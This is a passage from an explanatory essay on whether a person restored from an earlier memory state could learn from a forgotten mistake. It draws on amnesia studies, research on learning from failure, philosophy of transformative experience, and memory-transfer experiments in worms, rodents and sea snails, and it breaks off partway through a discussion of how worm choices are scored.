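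The experiment also shows a limit of the errorless-learning account. E.P. and G.P. must have chosen the wrong object many times, and they had no event memories of these errors, yet they eventually stopped making them. There were only two objects to choose between and the same one was always right, so enough repetition evidently overcame the early mistakes. This took them longer than it would take a healthy person, who can simply remember which object was right.

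When the researchers then stopped showing the objects in pairs, the patients failed, according to BioEd Online's *Humans learn without explicit thought*. They had learned what to do when a particular pair appeared, but they couldn't apply this to the objects separately.

Other studies have found similar limits. Oudman and colleagues describe a man with Korsakoff's syndrome who learned a method for squaring two-digit numbers over seven sessions. He applied it as quickly as seven healthy people, but he couldn't describe it or handle its exceptions. Patients who learned computer terms by the method of vanishing cues had trouble when the researchers reworded the definitions. A patient might answer "loop" when given "a repeated portion of a program" but need letter cues when given a description of what a loop is for.

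*Temporary amnesia from sleep loss* describes an experiment that suggests a reason. Researchers tracked the eyes of people looking at scenes they had seen before. Both healthy people and people with amnesia looked around less when a scene was unchanged. If an object had moved, healthy people looked longer at the change, even when they hadn't consciously noticed it, but people with amnesia did not look longer. They had retained something about the scene but not how its objects were arranged. Someone who can't separate a situation into its parts and remember how they fit together will find it hard to recognise the same danger in a different arrangement.

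Not every memory disorder has this effect. Early results from Myers (2022) suggest that people with damage to the medial temporal lobes learn a simple task normally but have difficulty applying what they learned to a new one. People with damage to the basal forebrain, near the front and base of the brain, learn slowly but can apply what they learned to new tasks.

Habits also vary in how rigid they are. In a mirror-reading experiment, people with amnesia practised reading reversed words on three consecutive days. They got faster at reading new words as well as repeated ones, and those with Korsakoff's syndrome still had the skill 13 weeks later. Augusto (2011), in *Unconscious knowledge*, reports that people who unconsciously learn a pattern in strings of letters often do fairly well when the letters change but the pattern stays the same. The transfer is usually incomplete because the knowledge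 remains partly tied to how the original examples looked or sounded.

### Conflicting results from a gambling game

Real mistakes don't always hurt immediately, and good decisions sometimes turn out badly. The Iowa Gambling Task imitates this. A player repeatedly takes cards from four decks. Two decks pay large rewards but lose money in the long run, while the other two pay smaller rewards but leave the player ahead. Healthy players gradually learn to prefer the second pair.

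Turnbull and Evans (2006) gave the task to SL, an 85-year-old man with profound amnesia after a stroke. He played once a week for three weeks, and the pattern of rewards changed between sessions, so he couldn't rely on earlier preferences for particular decks. Each week he did at least as well as healthy players. He didn't remember the earlier sessions or recognise the examiner. Even so, while at first he was polite and kept asking the same questions, as people do in transient global amnesia, he later greeted the examiner warmly and asked far fewer questions.

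In the same year, Gutbrod, Krouzel and colleagues reported in *Decision-making in amnesia* (2006) that most of their patients never learned which decks to choose. In *Declarative memory is critical for sustained advantageous complex decision-making* (2009), Gupta, Duff and colleagues tried to find out why the results differed. Their patients averaged 63 on a standard memory scale, compared with 100 for the general population.

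| Study | People with amnesia | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnbull and Evans | 1, after a stroke | Three weekly sessions, with the pattern changed each time | As good as healthy players or better |
| Gutbrod and colleagues | 11, with damage in various places | 100 choices, 10 seconds apart | 9 did no better than chance |
| Gupta and colleagues | 5, with damage to the hippocampus on both sides | Played with a 6-second delay between choices and again without one | None came to prefer the good decks |

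The delay doesn't explain the difference, since Gupta and colleagues' patients failed with or without one. It was a plausible explanation because SL had played without a delay, and a person with amnesia could lose track of the game during the ten seconds that Gutbrod and colleagues needed to measure the players' skin responses.

The results may differ because the patients had different injuries. SL's stroke may have spared a part of the brain that the others had lost, and Turnbull and colleagues accept that he may be a relatively rare case. Two of Gutbrod and colleagues' eleven patients also developed a preference, and a man with Alzheimer's disease performed consistently above chance over three weeks. The successes therefore didn't all come from one laboratory. Still, 14 of the 17 people in the table didn't learn the game, so learning like SL's is possible in amnesia but not usual.

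The game is also harder than it looks because, as *The role of the hippocampus in flexible cognition and social behavior* points out, a player has to combine varied wins and losses into one overall judgment of each deck and ignore results that don't fit it. Suppose a deck pays $10 a card but every tenth card also costs $150. Ten cards lose $50 overall, but the player wins on nine of them. Boswell's "bad" acquaintance was always bad, so any single meeting gave Boswell the right impression.

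Healthy players may also have help from conscious knowledge. Turnbull and colleagues describe a study by Maia and McClelland in which players could report within 20 choices which decks felt good or bad, and by 50 most could correctly name the good ones. If healthy players succeed partly because of this knowledge, a person who can't retain it has to rely on feelings alone. SL apparently could succeed that way, but most of the others couldn't.

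The patients who failed did feel their losses, since their skin responses in Gutbrod and colleagues' study differed for larger and smaller punishments. Healthy players also developed a stronger response *before* choosing from a bad deck than before choosing from a good one, but most of the patients didn't. Even in the healthy players, this difference appeared well after they had started choosing the good decks, so it probably didn't cause their success.

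There is also evidence against the idea that people with amnesia choose recklessly because they can't imagine their own future. Rosenbaum, Kwan and colleagues tested this in *No evidence of risk taking or impulsive behaviour* and, as the title indicates, found no evidence of either in the person they studied. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* reports that patients with hippocampal damage showed no preference for any deck, as you would expect if they hadn't learned what the decks were worth. Reckless players would have favored the decks with large rewards.

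Patients with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes do favor those decks. The game's inventors designed it for such people, who often have normal intelligence but keep entering unsuitable relationships and business deals. Unlike most of the people with amnesia, some of these patients worked out which decks were bad and said so, but they kept choosing them.

### Which mistakes need event memory

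A learned disposition works best on its own when the danger looks much the same each time and the same response always avoids it. Claparède's hand, Boswell's unpleasant acquaintance and E.P.'s pairs of objects all fit this description. One painful event may be enough to teach the disposition. Otherwise, the person needs many repetitions or training that prevents wrong guesses. If Shriya had practised opening her parachute at the sound of an altitude alarm, the habit could save her even if she remembered none of the practice jumps.

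Conscious memory matters more when the wrong answer is still the first to come to mind, when the results of a choice vary, or when the danger returns in an unfamiliar form. Shriya's habit wouldn't help if the alarm failed, or if she borrowed equipment that gave a different signal. She would need to know what the alarm had been for. A habit is also less reliable when a rule that usually works has a rare exception, because every ordinary day strengthens the rule.

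She may not need *event* memory in particular, though. The injuries that destroy it usually make new facts very hard to learn too, so the experiments rarely test one without the other. A person could reject "BRICK" next time just by knowing it is the wrong answer, without remembering having guessed it. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* reports that some people with amnesia can learn new facts when researchers keep errors and other misleading information to a minimum. For them, a fact might substitute for the missing event memory, but they learn it slowly and may not be able to use it when the question changes.

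These patients are an imperfect model of a restored self. Many have other problems besides memory loss. People with Korsakoff's syndrome, for example, often find it hard to stop a response once they have started it, so they might repeat an error even if they remembered it. A restored self has no injury and forms new memories normally, so if it repeats the old mistake and survives, it can learn from it as anyone else would.

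A restored self may also have lost more of the past than Claparède's patient, who kept her fear because her own brain had gone through the pinprick. Turnbull and colleagues warn that carers who speak harshly to people with Alzheimer's disease may leave bad feelings behind even when the patients forget the words. In *The Redaction Machine*, Jane's shouting leaves no such feelings in Susan after a reset. A restored self likewise has no unexplained fear from the period it lost to protect it.

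## Being told about the mistake

A restored self can remember whatever people tell it about the gap. When Shriya wakes in August, Alaleh can tell her that she misjudged her height and opened her parachute too late. If Shriya had survived the mistake, she would know that something had gone wrong and perhaps why, but she might also have practised until she could open her parachute in time, and she would probably feel uneasy the next time she saw the ground coming up.

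Alaleh can pass on the fact in one sentence, and the reason just as easily if anyone knows it. But the only witness to the misjudgment had two seconds to notice it and told nobody, so Alaleh has to rely on the investigators. If they wrongly blame a sticking cord, Shriya will buy a new parachute and go on misjudging her height.

Skills such as knitting and judging height by eye are much harder to pass on in words, but sometimes a good instruction makes the skill unnecessary. If an instructor tells Shriya to pull the cord when her altimeter reads 1,000 metres, she doesn't need to judge her height by eye and only has to remember to check the altimeter.

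That leaves the unease, which might seem the least likely of all to survive being put into words.

### Fear learned from instructions

In *Learned Fear of "Unseen" Faces After Pavlovian, Observational, and Instructed Fear* (2004), Andreas Olsson and Elizabeth Phelps tested whether words can produce a bodily fear response. They showed people pictures of angry faces, one of which signalled a mild electric shock. Some participants felt the shocks themselves. Others watched another person receive them and react with distress. The rest were only told which face would come with a shock. The researchers then measured how much each participant sweated at the sight of the faces.

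All three groups reacted more strongly to the dangerous face, and to a similar degree. A patient with a damaged amygdala can know which signal is dangerous without feeling afraid, but in healthy people, knowing apparently causes some of the fear.

In another part of the experiment, the researchers showed each face very briefly and covered it at once with a different picture, so that participants were not aware of having seen it. Those who had felt the shocks or watched someone else get them still reacted to the dangerous face, but those who had only been told about the shocks did not. Psychologists disagree about how to establish that someone hasn't seen a picture, and some participants may have glimpsed the faces. That would make the faces less "unseen" than the paper's title implies, but it wouldn't explain why only the instructed group failed to react.

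So a person seems to need to consciously recognize a danger before feeling a fear learned from words. If Shriya has only heard about the accident, she may tense up once she notices how large the trees look. A survivor might tense up before noticing anything, and that difference could matter in a fall.

The evidence on avoidance is more encouraging for Shriya. Dymond, Schlund and colleagues (2012) found that people avoided a threat about as often after instructions as after learning for themselves.

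Since watching worked where telling failed, a film of the August jump might give Shriya something closer to a survivor's fear, especially if she tried to empathize with the woman in it. *Vicarious Fear Learning Depends on Empathic Appraisals and Trait Empathy* reports that people learned fear most strongly from another person's shocks when they deliberately increased their empathy for that person. Shriya might find this easy, because the woman in the film is as much like her as anyone could be, or she might find the film unbearable and look away.

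### A gamble described and a gamble sampled

For rare dangers, a description can have a stronger effect than experience. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students in Israel a series of choices between gambles. Half read the odds on a screen. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, one for each gamble. Each press showed a random result from that gamble, and these students could press as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for real money.

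One choice was between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. The gamble loses 0.1 × 32 = 3.2 points on average, so the certain loss is slightly better. Of the students who read the odds, 64 per cent chose the certain loss, compared with only 28 per cent of those who pressed the buttons.

A student who wants to lose as few points as possible on average should take the certain loss of 3 if she thinks the chance of losing 32 is above 3/32, or about 9.4 per cent. The true chance is 10 per cent, so a slight underestimate is enough to change her choice. People tend to choose as if a small probability were larger than it is when they read about it, and smaller when they learn about it by sampling. This is partly because a small sample often misses the rare outcome. The students typically pressed each button about seven times, and the chance of drawing seven times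 from this gamble without seeing the big loss is 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent.

In this problem, 12 of the 25 students who sampled saw the loss less often than its odds implied, and all 12 took the gamble. Of the other 13, only 6 did. Recent draws also had more influence. Across all the problems, the second half of a student's draws predicted 75 per cent of the final choices, and the first half predicted 59 per cent. A rare event is less likely to have happened recently, so it has less influence even on someone who has seen it.

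Critics object that much of this is just sampling error. A student who never drew the loss didn't underweight it, because she didn't know it existed. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) discusses this objection and argues that the effect goes beyond sampling error. For the restored Shriya, the cause makes little practical difference. If she has, say, fifty safe jumps behind her, her own experience is a sample of fifty draws without an accident. If her real chance of a fatal misjudgment is 1 in 50 on each jump, Alaleh's news may bring her closer to the truth than her own jumps have. She may well be more careful than another skydiver with the same fifty jumps and no dead predecessor.

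She could also become too careful and give up a sport she would probably have survived for years. Alaleh's story doesn't include the odds of dying, and one vivid death can easily make another seem certain.

The effect of a warning can fade as well. When people know the odds and then make the same choice repeatedly, seeing the result each time, their experience soon outweighs what they were told. Offered a certain loss of 1 or a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20, they tend to prefer the certain loss at first but come to favor the gamble in fewer than five rounds. Someone who gambles five times has a 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent, chance of losing nothing. Shriya's first few jumps after the restoration may therefore be her most careful. Each safe landing would make the accident seem less relevant, unless somebody reminds her of it.

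### Whether the failure feels like her own

Shriya might think of the accident as something she did or as something that happened to another woman. This could affect how much she learns from it, because people seem to respond differently to their own failures than to other people's.

In *Learning from My Success and from Others’ Failure*, KC, Staats and Gino (2013) followed 71 Massachusetts surgeons over ten years as they learned a new kind of heart bypass operation, performed while the heart is still beating. The researchers studied 6,516 operations and counted one as a failure if the patient died in hospital afterwards. They estimated how a patient's odds of death varied with the surgeon's own record and the records of colleagues at the same hospital. They adjusted for the patient's age and illnesses, lasting differences between surgeons and hospitals, and the date.

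| One more earlier operation of this kind | Odds that the next patient dies |
|---|---|
| The surgeon's own patient died | 19 per cent higher |
| The surgeon's own patient survived | 0.7 per cent lower |
| A colleague's patient died | 3.5 per cent lower |
| A colleague's patient survived | No clear change |

About 3 per cent of the patients died. From that baseline, a surgeon's next patient has about a 3.5 per cent risk of dying after one more death among the surgeon's own patients, and about a 2.9 per cent risk after one more death among a colleague's.

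KC and colleagues explain the pattern by people's tendency to blame their own failures on bad luck or difficult circumstances, and other people's failures on carelessness or lack of ability. A surgeon who thinks a patient was too ill to save has no reason to operate differently next time. When a colleague's patient dies, the same surgeon may want to know what the colleague did wrong.

A surgeon's own failures did less damage, or even helped, after enough successes. In one version of the model, each further death changed the logarithm of the odds by 0.521 − 0.00189*s*, where *s* is the number of the surgeon's earlier successes. This falls to zero at about 276 successes, beyond which a failure would go with better results. The surgeons averaged only 92 operations each, so most were probably far short of that number.

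These numbers have other possible explanations. A surgeon whose skill is declining will have more deaths early and still more later, without having learned anything wrong from the early ones. The researchers found no link between a surgeon's past failures and the measured risk of later patients, which makes it less likely that some surgeons got sicker patients, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out changes they didn't measure. They also had no data on how surgeons explained the deaths, or on which deaths among their colleagues' patients they had heard about. The benefit of a colleague's failure was statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, which is weaker than the usual 5 per cent.

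If KC and colleagues are right about the cause, Shriya is in an odd but promising position. Because she doesn't remember the jump, she may be able to judge it as calmly as she would a stranger's and admit that the jumper was careless. People who judge a stranger's mistake can usually tell themselves that they would never be so careless. Shriya can't say that with much confidence, because the jumper had her eyesight, her habits and her nerve. But if she takes the accident personally, she may blame it on the wind.

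### Experiments with right and wrong answers

Experiments can separate success from failure more cleanly than hospital records can. *Not Learning From Failure* (Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach, 2019) reports five studies with 1,674 people in total. Participants answered questions with only two possible answers. For instance, according to Chicago Booth's *Is learning from your mistakes a myth?*, the researchers asked telemarketers how much money US companies lose each year through poor customer service. Participants then found out whether they were right or wrong, and either result was enough to work out the correct answer.

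On a later test, participants who had been told they were wrong did worse than those told they were right. They also remembered fewer of their original answers. But they learned as much from other people's failures as from other people's successes. The researchers concluded that people's own failures hurt their opinion of themselves, so they stop paying attention, and that other people's failures don't have this effect.

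One of the main tasks faces a serious objection. In that task, a participant guesses which of two symbols in an invented script means an animal, and later has to say which of the same two symbols means a non-living object. If she ignores the feedback and sticks to her first guess, she will get the second question right only if that guess was right. *Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)* argues that the scoring can therefore make people seem to learn less from failure than from success when they have learned the same amount from both.

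A small model with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Let *k* be the proportion of people who take in the feedback, and let *c* be the chance that anyone else answers consistently with her first guess. The expected test scores are

after success: k + (1 − k)c

after failure: k + (1 − k)(1 − c).

If *k* is 0.4 in both groups and *c* is 0.7, the scores are 82 per cent and 58 per cent, even though the same proportion of each group learned. This might also explain why other people's failures did no harm, since someone who has only seen another person's guess has no guess of her own to stick to.

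In *Reply to “A Tendency to Answer Consistently Can Generate Apparent Failures to Learn From Failure”*, the original researchers accept that consistency explains the result in some tasks but deny that it explains theirs. They argue that this explanation requires people to stick with a first intuition even after learning something new, and that their participants had no reason to do so.

Keith, Horvath and colleagues (2021), in *Failure to Learn From Failure is Mitigated by Loss-Framing*, repeated the symbol task in two experiments with 260 people each and found the same gap, but it shrank when payment was framed in terms of losses. Some participants started with 50 cents and earned another 50 for each correct answer on the test, while others started with two dollars and lost 50 cents for each wrong answer. The final payments were the same, but only the first group did clearly worse after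 failure. In the second experiment, showing participants the correct answer also seemed to narrow the gap, although the statistical test was inconclusive.

*Learning from failure* (2024) added six experiments with 1,306 people. In its earlier experiments, participants learned less after failure than after success, as usual. In the last, they learned a rule and received a short lesson on it after the feedback. Failure then did not impair learning, and in some conditions participants learned new material better after failure than after success.

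These exceptions fit Shriya's case rather well. She has a lot to lose, Alaleh can tell her exactly what she should have done, and she can take a lesson before she jumps again. But unlike everyone in these experiments, she hears the question and the answer together, without having made a guess first.

Being told a question and its answer together may be the least effective way to learn. *Learning from Failure Is Like Learning from Unsolicited Advice* (Fishbach, 2026) reviews evidence that people learn less from failing than from succeeding, but more from failing than from reading questions with their answers. People who try a question first become curious about the answer. Those who were confident in a wrong answer are especially likely to learn from the correction.

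This suggests a better way for Alaleh to break the news. Before explaining anything, she could show Shriya the view from the plane and the view from 600 metres and ask her when she would pull the cord. Shriya judges height as her predecessor did, so she may well give the same answer, and she can discover the mistake safely on the ground. Unlike a person with severe amnesia, who might remember only the wrong guess, Shriya can also remember the correction.

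Shriya would also have to want to know about the mistake. Fishbach describes a game with three closed boxes, containing a gain of 80 cents, a gain of 20 cents and a loss of 20 cents. Before choosing a box, players can find out where either the small gain or the loss is. Players who locate the loss can choose between the two gains and win 50 cents on average, while those who locate the small gain can average at most 30 cents, by choosing between the other two boxes. About a third of players still asked where the small gain was. Shriya might likewise prefer to hear about the good parts of her summer.

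### What testimony can't convey

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences teach you things that nobody can tell you. You can't know what a durian tastes like until you eat one, however many people describe it. Her best-known example is having a child, which teaches you what being a parent is like and may also change what you care about.

Her argument concerns big decisions, and it goes roughly like this.

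1. When you choose between two ways of living, you normally compare how good each would be for you.
2. How good it would be depends partly on what it would be like to live it.
3. With some experiences, you can find out what they are like only by having them.
4. So before you have had such an experience, you can't make the comparison in the normal way.

Other parents' testimony doesn't solve the problem, because you still don't know what being a parent would be like for you. Having a child may also change your preferences, and you would then have to decide whether to follow the ones you have now or the ones you would have later. Paul suggests that you can still choose rationally if you base the choice on whether you want to discover what the new life is like.

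Elizabeth Harman replies in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (2015) that you can learn from testimony which choice would be better even if you can't learn what the experience would be like. A cookbook's warning about hot handles lets you avoid a burn without knowing what one feels like.

Being told about a mistake is usually enough to avoid it. Shriya doesn't need to know what it was like to see the ground too late. But David Lewis's *What Experience Teaches* (1988) points to a loss that Harman's reply doesn't cover. Lewis held that knowing what an experience is like consists of the abilities to remember it, imagine it and recognise it when it comes again. If he was right, someone who has only heard about a danger may know that it is bad and still be slow to recognise it.

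### The file about the partner

In the discussion under *The Redaction Machine*, a reader proposes resetting often and using notes to keep the important facts. The story's author worries that knowing the facts without having lived through them might change a person's personality in strange ways. He imagines waking up to find your beloved partner gone and a file from your past self explaining that she was a monster and that you were right to leave her.

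Suppose Shriya is restored to her state in March, when she was living happily with a woman called Ines. According to the file, Ines began reading Shriya's messages in May, turned her against her friends and took her savings, and Shriya's predecessor left in July. The restored Shriya knows the facts and the reasons, but she still loves Ines as much as she did in March and remembers a long run of good days with her. If Ines calls that evening, Shriya may want very much to believe there has been a misunderstanding.

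Paul's argument explains why the file might not persuade her. She can read that June was unbearable without knowing what it was like, so she may go along with the separation while feeling that someone else decided it. Harman's reply still gives her a good reason to stay away. Her predecessor is also an exceptionally good witness, because she had all of Shriya's tastes and memories up to March and knows how someone like Shriya responded to living with Ines after that.

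But the predecessor may have changed in the meantime. If she changed her mind about Ines because she discovered the thefts, Shriya can read about the thefts and change hers too. If she left because she no longer wanted children and Ines did, Shriya might reasonably choose differently, because she may still want them.

Even if Shriya accepts everything she is told, she may learn only to avoid Ines. Her predecessor had months to notice how concern turned into control, and might spot it early in somebody else. Shriya has only a list of things Ines did, and the next person may do different things. A description of the general pattern would help her more than a longer list.

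She also has to decide whether to believe the file. Her predecessor wrote it after a painful separation and had a motive to justify her decision, and somebody else could have altered it since. Another reader in the discussion recommends spot-checking such notes. Shriya could compare the dates of the missing money with her bank statements, and ask the friends she stopped seeing what they remember of May.

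## How to tell whether a memory was transferred

Suppose the restored Shriya opens her parachute in time on her next three jumps. A transferred memory of August could explain this, but so could luck, better light or general caution.

The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a result favors one explanation over another. It is the probability of the result if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Suppose that Shriya would have a 0.02 chance of opening late on each jump if she had a lesson from August, and a chance of p if she didn't. If the jumps are independent, the likelihood ratio for three safe ones is

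(0.98 / (1 − p))³.

If p is 0.9, the ratio is about 940, and someone who started out undecided about whether she had the lesson should be 99.9 per cent sure after three safe jumps. If p is 0.2, the ratio is about 1.8, and she should be only 65 per cent sure. The ratio would then pass 20 only after 15 safe jumps in a row. If the three jumps were so alike that the first result determined the other two, the ratio would drop to 9.8 for a p of 0.9 and 1.2 for a p of 0.2.

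Even a ratio of 940 supports only the claim that Shriya has the lesson, not any claim about how she got it. If a warning from Alaleh would also have lowered her chance of error to 0.02, three safe jumps are just as likely after a warning as after a transfer, so the ratio between those two explanations is 1. General caution is almost as hard to rule out, because if it would have lowered her chance of error to 0.05, the ratio is only 1.1 in favor of a specific lesson.

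Suppose she opens late once in the three jumps and survives. If p is 0.2, this result is six to seven times as likely without the lesson as with it, so it is fair evidence against a lesson that works that well. But a transferred memory might help only a little. If it lowered her chance of error only from 0.2 to 0.15, one late opening would be almost as likely with the memory as without it. People do repeat mistakes they remember. The gamblers with frontal-lobe damage could name the bad decks and still kept choosing from them.

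### Worms that ate other worms

Researchers have faced the same problem with animals since the 1950s. In 1955 Robert Thompson and James McConnell reported that they had trained planarians, small freshwater flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a fragment. They repeatedly shone a light on a worm and gave it an electric shock until it reacted to the light alone. Planarians are cannibals, so McConnell later fed trained worms to untrained ones. The cannibals reacted to the light on their first day of training, as though the memory had been transferred to them.

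The apparent transfer of memory could instead have been *sensitisation*, a general increase in an animal's responsiveness after strong or painful stimulation. A worm that has had many shocks may flinch at a light without having connected the light with shocks. If eating a shocked worm somehow makes another worm more responsive, the second worm will flinch at the light too.

In 1966 Allan Jacobson and colleagues tried to rule this out with a *pseudoconditioned* group, which got as many lights and shocks as the trained worms, but at unrelated times. They extracted RNA, a molecule that cells copy from DNA and use to build proteins and control genes, from both groups and injected it into untrained worms. Only RNA from the trained worms had an effect. Both groups had received as many shocks, so the difference seemed to come from what the donors had learned about the light.

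Samuel Gershman, who works on learning and memory at Harvard, defended these experiments in *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (2022). By his count, only one published attempt to reproduce the worm transfer had failed. In *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms*, Kelso, Snyder and Gershman (2026) went back to the first step, training the worms, and copied Jacobson's method as closely as they could. Twelve worms had 125 trials over two days, each with three seconds of light and a shock in the last second. They counted how often a worm contracted after the light came on but before the shock. Another twelve worms went through the pseudoconditioning procedure.

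Jacobson's trained worms made about 1.4 more contractions with each block of 25 trials. The Harvard worms showed no increase and did no better than the pseudoconditioned ones. The researchers also tried ultraviolet light, a second species, worms from the Michigan river where McConnell probably collected his, and a computer program that measured changes in body shape. They found no sign of learning in any of these experiments.

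It was hard to decide whether a worm had contracted. Two scorers agreed on 92 per cent of trials, but mostly because neither saw a contraction. When at least one saw a contraction, they agreed only 22 per cent of the time. When movements are this ambiguous, a scorer who expects trained worms to contract could easily see more contractions in them.

If McConnell's worms never learned to connect light with shock, the worms that ate them can't have acquired a memory of the connection. But one failure doesn't disprove the earlier successes. A historical review counted 36 successful experiments with light and shock against seven published failures. Journals are more likely to publish successes, but several laboratories succeeded independently, and Kelso and colleagues admit they can't explain why their own results were so different.

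A failed replication can also be wrong. *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (Gershman, Balbi and colleagues, 2021) describes researchers who could not reproduce some early findings about the single-celled organism *Stentor*, apparently because they had used the wrong species. The Harvard team did use Jacobson's species, but it may have missed an unrecorded detail of his method.

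### Brain extracts from trained rodents

In 1965 four laboratories reported transferring memories between rodents by injecting material from the brains of trained animals into untrained ones. One of the researchers, Georges Ungar, believed the memory was in a peptide, a short chain of amino acids. He treated brain extracts with enzymes before injecting them. An enzyme that breaks up peptides eliminated the effect, but one that breaks up RNA didn't.

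This comparison suggested what kind of molecule was responsible, but it didn't show that the molecule contained a memory. A peptide that only made animals more timid would have produced the same result.

By the mid-1970s researchers had done hundreds of these experiments, and some had moved on to goldfish and chickens. According to a 1971 tally, about half had succeeded. If transfer were impossible and each experiment had a 5 per cent chance of a false success, 200 experiments should have produced about 10 successes, not 100. In *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity*, Gershman finds it hard to believe that none of the successes were real.

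But the calculation assumes that researchers published their failures as readily as their successes, and that chance was the only source of false successes. A trained rat may be more stressed or aroused than one that stayed in its cage, and its brain chemistry may differ for that reason alone. If its brain extract then changes another animal's behavior, the experiment looks like a success. A hundred laboratories could all get this false result if none of them controlled for stress and arousal.

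Other groups soon reported failures. Researchers also found that injecting RNA into an animal's abdomen didn't measurably change the amount of RNA in its brain. Ungar could reply that those groups had tested the wrong molecule, but few peptides get from the blood into the brain either. Laboratories also differed in how they purified and heated their extracts and in how much they injected, so a believer could always blame a failure on these differences. Most neuroscientists eventually gave up on the subject.

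### Worms with new heads

In 2013, Tal Shomrat and Michael Levin tested planarians again, using a machine that trained the worms and tracked their movements, which removed the problem of unreliable scorers. The worms learned to associate food with the feel of the floor of their dish, according to *Vertically- and horizontally-transmitted memories*. *Evolution of memory system‐related genes* notes that they could remember a familiar environment for at least 14 days, which is longer than a planarian needs to grow a new head. Shomrat and Levin cut off the trained worms' heads and let the tails regrow them. The regrown worms didn't show the memory at first, but after a short reminder they did better than untrained worms.

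Samuel, Hakes and colleagues (2026), in *Retention and Distribution of Dopamine-Dependent Reward Memory in Regenerating Planaria*, tested pieces of worm before new heads grew. Planarians normally prefer a rough surface to a smooth one. The researchers put 15 worms on a smooth surface with sugar water for half an hour a day, and after 12 days the worms preferred the smooth surface. They then cut each worm in two and placed the pieces on the rough side of a dish. Half an hour later, 27 of the 30 pieces had moved to the smooth side, so at least 12 of the 15 brainless tails had moved. Of 20 pieces from untrained worms, only 4 were on the smooth side.

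The untrained worms hadn't spent 12 days getting used to the smooth surface, so familiarity might explain the difference. But 14 of 15 worms that had the same training with a drug that blocks dopamine, a chemical involved in reward, still preferred the rough surface, which makes familiarity a less likely explanation. A bigger puzzle is how planarians without brains could do this, since *Vertically- and horizontally-transmitted memories* describes them as having no complex responses.

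In both experiments the tail had been trained as part of the original worm, so neither experiment transferred a memory from one animal to another. The results do suggest that some of what an animal learns may lie outside its brain. If that were true of people, a mind restored from a snapshot of the brain alone would lack that learning.

### RNA from shocked sea snails

The best-known modern transfer experiment used the sea snail *Aplysia*. When something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout, the snail pulls the siphon in. In *RNA from Trained Aplysia Can Induce an Epigenetic Engram for Long-Term Sensitization* (2018), Bédécarrats, Chen and colleagues gave snails five bouts of electric tail shocks on each of two days. A day after the second round, these snails withdrew the siphon for an average of 56 seconds when it was lightly touched. Snails that had received no shocks withdrew it for about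 one second.

The researchers then extracted RNA from the nervous systems of both groups and injected it into snails that had never been shocked. A day later they touched the new snails' siphons. The seven snails with RNA from shocked donors withdrew for an average of 38 seconds, compared with 5.4 seconds for the seven with RNA from the other donors. The person timing the reflex didn't know which RNA each snail had received.

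The effect seems to depend on small chemical tags that cells attach to their DNA. These tags affect how active particular genes are. When the researchers injected a drug that prevents this tagging, snails with RNA from shocked donors withdrew for only 1.4 seconds. Ordinary sensitisation, which a snail gets from its own shocks, also depends on this tagging.

The experiment used few snails, but the effect was large and the timing was blind. The obvious weakness is that the control donors hadn't been through anything unpleasant, so the RNA might have passed on a general after-effect of the shocks. Bédécarrats and colleagues would partly agree, because sensitisation is a general after-effect of shocks. They call it a *nonassociative* memory, meaning the animal hasn't learned to connect one thing with another.

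The recipients gave no sign of remembering an event. The donors had been shocked on the tail, while the recipients withdrew their siphons for longer after a harmless touch elsewhere. Nothing in the recipients' behavior showed that they connected the touch with a shock, let alone recalled having had one. Each injection also combined RNA from four or five donors, each of which had been through ten bouts of shocks. If a recipient had acquired a memory of an event, it would be hard to say which donor or which bout it came from.

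It isn't clear that the snails acquired a lesson either. The donors hadn't made a mistake, since the shocks came whatever they did. If a restored Shriya received something similar from her predecessor, she might open her parachute earlier because she was jumpy, but she would also startle more easily at unrelated things, such as a doorbell.

A detailed memory would probably be much harder to inject. Most neuroscientists think the brain stores long-term memories by changing the strength of particular *synapses*, the junctions between nerve cells. Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019), in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, review the evidence for this view and find it strong but not conclusive. Glanzman, who also worked on the snail experiment, doubts the view. The three describe a test called *mimicry*, in which researchers would copy the synaptic changes that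 an experience causes into an animal that never had the experience, then see whether it acquired the memory. They found very little evidence that anyone had done this successfully.

Injected RNA spreads through the whole animal, which may be enough to raise its general sensitivity. It is harder to see how the RNA would affect only the right few synapses. When the snail researchers added RNA from shocked donors to pairs of connected nerve cells in a dish, 5 of the 32 connections became much stronger, but on average there was no reliable change.

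### Avoidance inherited from a grandparent

The roundworm *C. elegans* eats bacteria and is initially attracted to PA14, a strain that makes it ill. After 24 hours on PA14, worms avoid it. Coleen Murphy's laboratory at Princeton reported in 2019 that four generations of these worms' descendants also avoid PA14, despite never having been exposed to it.

*Molecular requirements for C. elegans transgenerational epigenetic inheritance of pathogen avoidance* (Kaletsky, Moore and colleagues, 2025) traces this to P11, a small RNA that the bacterium makes. The Murphy laboratory engineered a harmless bacterium to make P11. Worms that fed on it didn't get ill, but they and their descendants still avoided PA14. So a worm apparently doesn't need to suffer from a mistake to pass on the avoidance. In another of the laboratory's experiments, similar to McConnell's, untrained worms began to avoid PA14 after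 eating the ground-up remains of trained ones.

Craig Hunter's laboratory at Harvard tried to reproduce the inheritance. Gainey, Shubin and Hunter (2025), in *Reported transgenerational responses to Pseudomonas aeruginosa in Caenorhabditis elegans are not robust*, found that trained worms reliably avoided PA14 and that their offspring, which were already developing inside their mothers around the time of the training, sometimes did. The grandoffspring avoided it in only one of nine experiments with normal worms, and in that experiment their parents hadn't. The team tried different temperatures, light and darkness, and bacteria from the Murphy laboratory, but still could not reproduce the inheritance.

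Part of the dispute is about how to record a worm's choice. Researchers place worms between a spot of PA14 and a spot of their usual food and count how many are at each after an hour. The *choice index* is

(worms on usual food − worms on PA14) / (worms on either).

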